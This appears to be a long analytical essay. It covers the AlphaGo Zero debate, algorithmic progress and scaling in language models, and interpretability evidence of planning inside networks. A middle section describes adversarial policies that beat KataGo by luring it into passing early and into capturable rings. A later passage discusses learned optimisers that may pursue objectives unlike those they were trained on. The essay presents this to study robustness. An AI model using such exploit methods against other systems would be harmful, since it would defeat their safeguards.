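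Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and he doubted that it was the last one needed or close to the last. Most practical software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought the best evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be would come from such systems, arguably including the human brain. He considered progress slow when averaged over all fields, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

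One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool to the collection, because a single learned network replaced most of the parts that earlier Go programs had used to capture facts about the game. The objection is fair because a tool that makes other tools unnecessary is evidence about how many are needed. But this evidence is about Go, where AlphaGo Zero's designers could list everything they had built in: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important.

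Yudkowsky's argument from speed also needs a qualification, because AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, learned quickly only by playing millions of games in a short time. It played 4.9 million in its first three days, about as many as 27 people would play at ten games a day for 50 years. An AI that had to learn from medical trials or building projects could not gain experience that quickly.

### How strong was the evidence?

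Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that either a few simple methods can do most of what general intelligence requires, or many different tools are needed. Suppose also that, in any one field over a few years, a simple learning method has a 10% chance of overtaking everything people have built if a few methods are enough, and a 5% chance if many tools are needed. Such a breakthrough in Go then favours the few-methods view by a factor of two.

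The percentages are deliberately low because Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Only their ratio matters. Hanson would probably have disputed the 5%. If powerful simple tools appear from time to time in either case, the figure might be 9% and the ratio only 1.1.

How Go came to people's attention matters at least as much. Suppose there are 20 comparable fields, including household robotics, legal advice and Go, and that the chances are 10% and 5% in each field, independently of the others.

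| What the observer counts | Probability if a few methods are enough | Probability if many tools are needed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough in Go, chosen in advance | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |
| A breakthrough in at least one of the 20 fields | 88% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Breakthroughs in exactly one of the 20 | 27% | 38% | 0.7 |
| Breakthroughs in exactly two | 29% | 19% | 1.5 |
| Breakthroughs in exactly three | 19% | 6% | 3.2 |

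Someone who picked Go beforehand and knows nothing about the other fields should use the ratio of 2. Someone who would have written about whichever field had a breakthrough, and hasn't checked the others, should use 1.4. Someone who knows that the other 19 fields had no breakthrough should count that too, which brings the ratio below one, so the evidence slightly favours the view that many tools are needed.

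Hanson compared the evidence from finding another powerful tool to the evidence from a big terrorist attack. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every day without one is slight evidence that they are not, and over the whole record the two may cancel out.

Yudkowsky had also considered the original AlphaGo a big deal in 2016, and a commenter in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* raised a similar objection, that his argument "proves too much". The commenter argued that people could have said the same when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess, because at the time they thought searching through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence.

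However, researchers had called Go a grand challenge for AI for years before anyone met it, which makes the ratio of 2 more reasonable. But Go also suited DeepMind's methods unusually well, because it has exact rules, both players can see the whole position, and it takes little compute to simulate. If a team picks a problem that fits its method, success is likely on either view, perhaps 90% against 80%, and the ratio is again about 1.1.

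AlphaGo Zero was not the only success of its kind. Another reader pointed out to Hanson that neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games. On the invented numbers, the second and third breakthroughs matter more than the first, because they raise the ratio from 0.7 to 1.5 and then to 3.2. AlphaGo Zero alone was therefore weak evidence, probably favouring Yudkowsky slightly. How far such simple methods would spread mattered much more.

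### From Go to other games

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. Silver and colleagues observed that earlier champion chess programs could not be adapted to other problems without considerable human effort. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with little such effort, although each game required its own trained network. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the rotations and reflections of the Go board, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. AlphaZero's results supported Yudkowsky's claim about methods only modestly, because the three games are similar.

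MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, removed a more important piece of human help, the exact rules that AlphaZero's search used to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero learned its own model, which predicted rewards, good moves and the likely winner well enough to search with. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set records on a collection of 57 Atari games, where nobody had given it the rules in a usable form. Atari games reward quick reactions to a moving screen, so MuZero could play a clearly wider range of games than AlphaZero.

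MuZero had to learn how each game behaved, but it still trained on a working copy of the game, which signalled when it had scored or won. The sceptics' test is how much people supply. DeepMind had removed the human games, then the facts specific to Go, then the rules used in the search, but people still supplied the goal.

### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary learned through a similar loop, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

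The first adversary worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

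With 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo was stronger than any human player, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

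Even amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games. Without a computer's help, the expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Nobody ran this test on AlphaGo Zero itself, because DeepMind did not release the program. But the same trick worked against several other strong Go programs. Wang and colleagues also report that a similarly trained attacker, built by Timbers and colleagues, beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica ran 800 simulations a move.

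KataGo's developers responded by adding some ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that newly trained adversaries could still beat it. They tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on ring positions.** A new ring attack beat KataGo's network from December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations a move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research from the non-profit FAR.AI, puts the figure at 27% with 65,536 simulations. Another new attack won 56% of games against the stronger network of May 2024, even at 65,536.
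- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** After each round, the defender could beat the adversaries it had already met. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations.
- **A different type of network.** KataGo's network examined the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it missed large rings. The researchers trained a new program based on a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

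The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results by mixing the two types of network. In 720 games that started from ring positions, the original adversary beat their mixed network 24% of the time, compared with 70% against an ordinary one. But they did not train a new adversary against it, which was the test that the other defences failed. KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often, but strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to this weakness.

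Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in almost all of those games, because neither side tries the odd positions where it fails. A human beginner can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still did not fully generalise from them.

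This limits what anyone can infer from AlphaGo Zero's rating. Silver and colleagues had credited it with a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts, including "life and death", or whether a group can avoid capture. KataGo made superhuman moves but misjudged life and death in positions an amateur could handle. People had therefore learned some things from centuries of play that self-play did not replace. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's reading but does little to support Hanson's, since nobody has shown that a larger collection of specialised tools would have avoided the problem.

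### After language models

General ability came from models trained to predict text, not from extending AlphaGo Zero from game to game, so Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was not the last tool needed. But its basic technique, reinforcement learning, later helped language models to reason.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about simplicity. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a very simple, off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computation was beating all sorts of specialised algorithms. In 2017 a reader who found Hanson's view more convincing had said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. That is roughly what happened to the networks themselves, although the training and the software around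 them have become more complicated. Translation, programming and legal questions also differ from one another much more than chess and shogi do, so success across them is far stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero was.

Yudkowsky's claim that "our accumulated skills are crap" has held up less well. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because the rules of Go let it generate unlimited experience. Language models, by contrast, became general by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing. Hanson was right to stress accumulated knowledge, but he expected it to enter AI through many separate components. Instead, one simple design absorbed much of it at once, as Yudkowsky had thought possible.

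Their original question about foom remains open. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was, because systems that generalise needed surprisingly little architectural complexity. He added that this made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence, because scaling could reach those levels without self-improvement. By 2024 several companies had models of roughly similar ability, which fits Hanson's doubts about one project outrunning everyone else. But Hanson based his estimate of centuries on the average pace of progress across many fields. That made sense while each field needed its own program, but much less once a single model could improve in many fields at once.

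## What general-purpose models took from narrow methods, and what was new

Language models have a good deal in common with game-playing programs, though they did not grow out of them. Both learn by gradient descent, and developers have more recently given language models something like search. Clustering plays a smaller part. Looking for each technique in current models helps show which narrow successes turned out to be steps towards them.

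### Optimisation in two stages

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining it reads a passage and gives every possible next token a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is", the actual next word is "Paris", and there are only three candidates.

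| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after one step | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | 42% | 1.58 | 65% |
| Lyon | 1.00 | 42% | 0.58 | 24% |
| big | 0.00 | 16% | −0.16 | 11% |

The slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is that word's probability, minus one if the word is correct. One step of gradient descent with a step size of one therefore raises the score of "Paris" by 0.58 and lowers the other two by 0.42 and 0.16. The loss falls from 0.86 to 0.43.

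Training a real model can't change these scores one at a time, because they come from billions of parameters that also produce all its other predictions. Each step changes every parameter slightly, so a change that helps with one sentence may worsen predictions on others. Over trillions of tokens, the changes that last tend to help with many sentences. This is a reason to expect training on broad text to produce broad skills, although each step follows the same rule used to train a narrow model.

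Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model marks them. Suppose it attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simplified version of a common method, training makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong attempts less likely. The strength of each change is the difference between the attempt's reward and the average, which is 0.75 for correct attempts and 0.25 for wrong ones.

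The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example, R1-Zero, in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The model learns nothing from this method when all eight attempts get the same reward. If it has a one in ten chance of solving a problem, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57% of the time. If its chance is one in 10,000, that happens less than 0.1% of the time. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model that started from random text would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining makes the model good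 enough to succeed occasionally, much as training on human games gave the first AlphaGo reasonable moves to improve on.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to give answers that people prefer. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly in this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On that measure, changing the objective made more difference than making the model over 100 times larger.

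### Search while answering

The simplest way to add search to a language model is to let it try a problem many times. If it solves the problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. However, it is difficult to tell which attempts succeeded.

In 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts helped a model fix real faults in published software. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt worked for 56% of the faults. Software tests could identify the successful attempts, so most of the extra successes were usable. By the end of 2025, the best models were fixing about 80% of the faults in a related benchmark on the first attempt.

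When there is no test to check answers, a program can sample several from the model and choose the most common one. Choosing the most common of 64 answers raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the competition questions from 71.0% to 86.7%. Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

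Long reasoning loosely resembles search. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and in it may try an approach, notice a contradiction and go back. Nobody programs these moves, and unlike AlphaZero, the model keeps no explicit tree of options or count of visits. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions. The tasks were puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs, and accuracy collapsed as the researchers added discs. A conventional search program would have kept working, only more slowly. Critics replied that some of the answers were too long for the models to write out in full. Whether or not they are right, a chain of thought is not a systematic search, though it can serve some of the same purposes.

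Extra computation during use can partly replace extra training. In 2021, Andy Jones showed this by training many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, on boards of up to nine by nine cells. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about a fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well, for example about 100 simulations a move instead of 1,500.

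Nobody has found such a simple exchange rate for language models. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and add that reasoning models cost much more to use. The rate must also depend on the task. Every game of Hex has a clear winner, but a model working on a business plan may have no reliable way to tell whether its tenth draft is better than its first.

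### Evolving programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a general-purpose model with a much older kind of search. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have "evolved" programs by making random changes, testing the results and keeping the best. Most random changes to a program break it. AlphaEvolve has language models propose the changes instead:

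1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it.
2. The system picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to a language model with their scores.
3. The model suggests an edit, which the system runs and scores.
4. Good programs go into a database, along with some that are merely different, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, in 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the four-by-four case in 7 × 7 = 49. The saving over Strassen's method grows with size because a program can treat a large matrix as a four-by-four grid of smaller ones, then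 divide each of those in the same way. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five such levels, which reduces the number of multiplications by about 10%.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

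Like AlphaGo, AlphaEvolve uses a trained network to propose candidates and a search to select among them. DeepMind's comparisons showed that results got worse without the evolutionary search, and also with only a smaller language model. The new part is that the same language models could suggest edits to programs about geometry, scheduling or chip design, whereas AlphaGo's policy network could suggest only Go moves. AlphaEvolve made search far more widely applicable, but people still chose each problem and wrote each scoring program.

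### Where clustering survives

Clustering once looked competitive with other methods in computer vision. Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng tested it in 2011 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They cut small patches out of the images and used k-means to sort them into as many as 4,000 groups, whose centres looked like edges and areas of colour. They then described each image by how close its patches were to each centre, and trained a simple classifier on those descriptions.

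This k-means method was right 79.6% of the time, better than any earlier published result, and it beat several more complicated ways of learning features from unlabelled images. But within about a year, networks that learned their features by gradient descent were approaching 90%, and the best now exceed 99%. Gradient descent can adjust every layer of a network to help with the final task, whereas k-means forms its groups without using any information about that task.

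Clustering has had a more lasting role in speech. Audio has no ready-made tokens, so researchers at Facebook used k-means to create prediction targets for HuBERT (2021). They first sorted short slices of sound into 100 groups, then hid parts of each recording and trained a network by gradient descent to predict the group numbers of the hidden slices. Next, they clustered the network's internal signals into 500 groups and trained again on these better labels.

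Many image and audio models use a close relative of clustering called vector quantisation, which replaces each small piece of data with the nearest entry in a learned list. The list can be learned with a running version of k-means, in which each entry moves towards the average of the pieces assigned to it. EnCodec, an audio compressor from 2022, can split each second of sound into 75 slices and describe each slice with eight entries, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Each choice takes 10 bits, so a second of sound needs 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits. A transformer can then predict these entries in much the same way as it predicts words.

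Developers also cluster documents or images to find near-duplicates in training data, but clustering plays a minor role in today's language models. Their tokens come mostly from merging common sequences of characters, and nearly all of their ability comes from gradient descent. Features learned from data did go on to beat features designed by hand, as the 2011 result suggested, but clustering was not the method that led to general vision.

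### How much progress came from scale?

Gradient descent is clearly central, but it is harder to say how much of the recent progress came from giving it more compute, because developers have also changed the kind of model and the training many times. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the loss of a given kind of model falls predictably as the model, the data and the compute grow.

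Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 38 tests of 179 models into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises a model's capability by about 0.39 units. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Dividing 0.30 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives roughly 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

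The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. On these figures, better methods account for a little over half of the progress and more compute for the rest. However, the estimate depends heavily on k, which was 0.20 for one of Meta's three model families and only 0.12 for another. Ho and colleagues therefore give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly gain in efficiency. The share of progress due to better methods then ranges from about a fifth to nine tenths, so their data show little more than that both methods and compute contributed.

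"Methods" in this calculation also includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on various combinations of published recipes and public data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year. They caution that research on models still mattered, since much of it made larger training runs possible. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from material of mixed quality.

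According to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He can now train a model that does equally well on a set of 22 tests for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Cheaper computing and better data contributed to this reduction along with better methods, so it does not measure progress in algorithms alone.

### What the loss figures add

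In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code kept out of their training. Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Comparing it with a model's final ability therefore gives some idea of what the later stages contributed. The scores below are from an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

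| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The other two comparisons come from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that the test conditions varied. Even so, differences in measurement can't easily explain a 22-point gap between models with about the same loss.

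Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. This counts against both the expectation that progress would come mainly from larger pretraining runs and the expectation that it would stop when those runs stopped producing gains.

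Pretraining then began to improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times, and adds that measured capabilities did not speed up as much.

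In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum contributor called gw suggests that a backlog of research and computing power, rather than a new discovery, could explain such a sharp change. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it applied the accumulated research and computing power at about the same time. If so, the jump came from scale and methods together, and the loss curve can't separate their effects. The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports this worry but does not share it.

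The arrival of reasoning models is easier to see in the record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. On Epoch AI's own index, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The blogger nostalgebraist looks at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. This would fit one new method reaching the two companies at different times.

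Anthropic has also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the announcement, backslashN notes that the count includes reinforcement learning, and another contributor adds that the largest models may still exceed the figure. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so most of these Claude models used at most about five times as much. On Ho and colleagues' average slope, a fivefold increase adds only 0.27 units, about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Better methods and data must explain most of the rest.

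Compute still matters. In remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and that compute remains an important basis for AI research.

### Why "scale or new methods" is a poor choice

Some methods help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its rival in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Suppose a company adopts the design and moves from the smaller run to the larger. It gains a factor of 100,000 from compute and four from the design, for a total of 400,000. If it adopts the design first, it sees an improvement of only 1.1 and may credit the rest to scale. If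 it scales up first, it sees the design deliver the full factor of four. The total gain is the same in either order, and no calculation can determine which account is correct.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that this happened with the transformer. Before 2017, leading language models often used a network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and must store everything it may need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can access any earlier token directly. When the researchers trained small versions of both, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

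One estimate is that new methods had improved efficiency about 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more in larger runs. The other improvements tested were mostly small, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. The largest models tested had only about 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. But the experiments themselves showed that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

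The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. These models' advantage over LSTMs with the same compute grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The first comparison shows rapid algorithmic progress and the second shows none, although the design never changes.

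Finding new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times the labour with the same compute for experiments makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. The exponents are only a guess, but the model explains why a company with more computers may also have better algorithms.

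Advocates of scale and those who think an idea is still missing can both cite the transformer as evidence. It was a new design, but it would have been only a modest improvement without the enormous training runs that followed. Reasoning models also combined a new idea with scale. They needed a new stage of training, and they used large amounts of compute both in that stage and while answering.

### What shared ancestry can't show

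Some narrow successes were steps towards general-purpose models. Gradient descent is the clearest case, and reinforcement learning is another. AlphaEvolve shows that evolutionary search became more useful once a language model could guide it. These cases count against the strong sceptical view that success at fixed tasks contributes nothing to broader ability.

But many celebrated successes contributed little to general-purpose models. Deep Blue's alpha-beta search and hand-tuned evaluation have almost no role in a language model, although in 1997 they had just produced the most famous result in AI up to then. K-means features led the CIFAR-10 test in 2011 but were soon obsolete there. We can identify the useful methods now because we know what came later, but at the time the fame of a result was a poor guide to which methods would prove useful.

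The methods that brought AI this far may not be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. In 2017, someone could have correctly argued that neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning would all be part of more general systems. But if they had concluded that developers only needed to extend self-play to harder games, they would have missed pretraining. Today's models could similarly have many of the right parts but still lack one.

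We would expect current models to use gradient descent whether they are close to general intelligence or will stall well short of it, because the method is so flexible. Its use is therefore hardly evidence for either possibility. The growing range of tasks that one trained model can handle is much better evidence, because a method limited to narrow problems would have been less likely to produce it.

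## Whether being built by optimisation limits what a system can do

If there were a limit to what systems built by optimisation could do, the growing range of tasks that one model can handle would be a poor guide to the future. People who call AI systems "only" optimisation often assume such a limit. They reason that gradient descent only reduces an error, so the system it produces can only repeat whatever gave a low error in training.

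Dismissing a system as "only gradient descent" confuses the process that trained it with the algorithm it runs. Suppose developers train a network to multiply three-digit numbers. It might store a table of all 810,000 products, or it might learn a procedure like long multiplication. Either way, gradient descent would have produced it, and it would make no errors on its training data. But the procedure might also work for four-digit numbers, which the table wouldn't cover.

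*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes this distinction more precise by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. However, gradient descent could produce a network that searches, if searching is a good way to reduce the error. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who make their own plans and sometimes decide not to have children.

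Under this definition, a system's behaviour alone can't show whether it is an optimiser. In 2019 there was little direct evidence either way about networks in practical use, but researchers have since looked inside several of them.

### Looking ahead without a search program

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source project that also produced BT4. They removed its usual tree search, leaving a 15-layer network that picks a move in a single pass. From 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Someone judging the position by its general appearance would have little reason to care about h4 on the first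 move.

The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the best move, ran the network on the altered position, and copied one square's numbers from that run into a run on the original position. In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square where the third move would land had an average effect large enough to reduce a 50% probability of playing the correct first move to 13%. Copying the numbers for the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would have reduced it only to about 37%.

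They also found a single connection, out of about 1.5 million, that carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Switching it off would have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could read the best third move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network takes future moves into account, at least in difficult positions. It is weaker evidence of search, because a search compares alternatives and these experiments examined only the best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead.

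Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the same network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the correct move if stopped partway through, but its final move was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers were biased towards safer moves, and 87% of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Weakening that bias let the network solve 71.7% of these puzzles. Its play therefore combines something like search with learned habits, and the two sometimes conflict.

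### A learned planner in a box-pushing game

The evidence of search is stronger for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be moved out, so careless moves can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaZero, this agent was not given the rules or a search procedure.

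Bush and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the agent's internal numbers for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions for the whole board formed a route from each box to a target. As the agent computed, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and when a route was blocked, the agent often switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

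To check that the plans affected what the agent did, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal numbers to represent "never step here" on the short route and a step towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

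Reinforcement learning can produce a planner that nobody programmed, and this one comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. But the agent's design suited the task, since its memory had the same grid layout as the board and it repeated its computation three times before each move. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

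### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may still plan beyond the next one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

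The researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added patterns for unrelated words, the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases across 25 poems. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The rest of the line changed too, so the model was writing towards a word it had already selected.

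Lindsey and colleagues found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These examples show what can happen inside a model, but not how often it happens.

Work on open models suggests that such planning is patchy. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must produce "an" if the next word is going to be "accountant". Only the largest of five Qwen-3 models, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" reliably. The two smallest always produced "a". In couplets, the researchers could often change the larger models' target rhyme, but the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had.

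Other groups got somewhat different results. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal numbers of models from three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning even in the smallest models tested, though it was weaker there. The studies use different tests of planning, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn planning piecemeal, for some kinds of sentence but not others.

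### Good directions from a bad map

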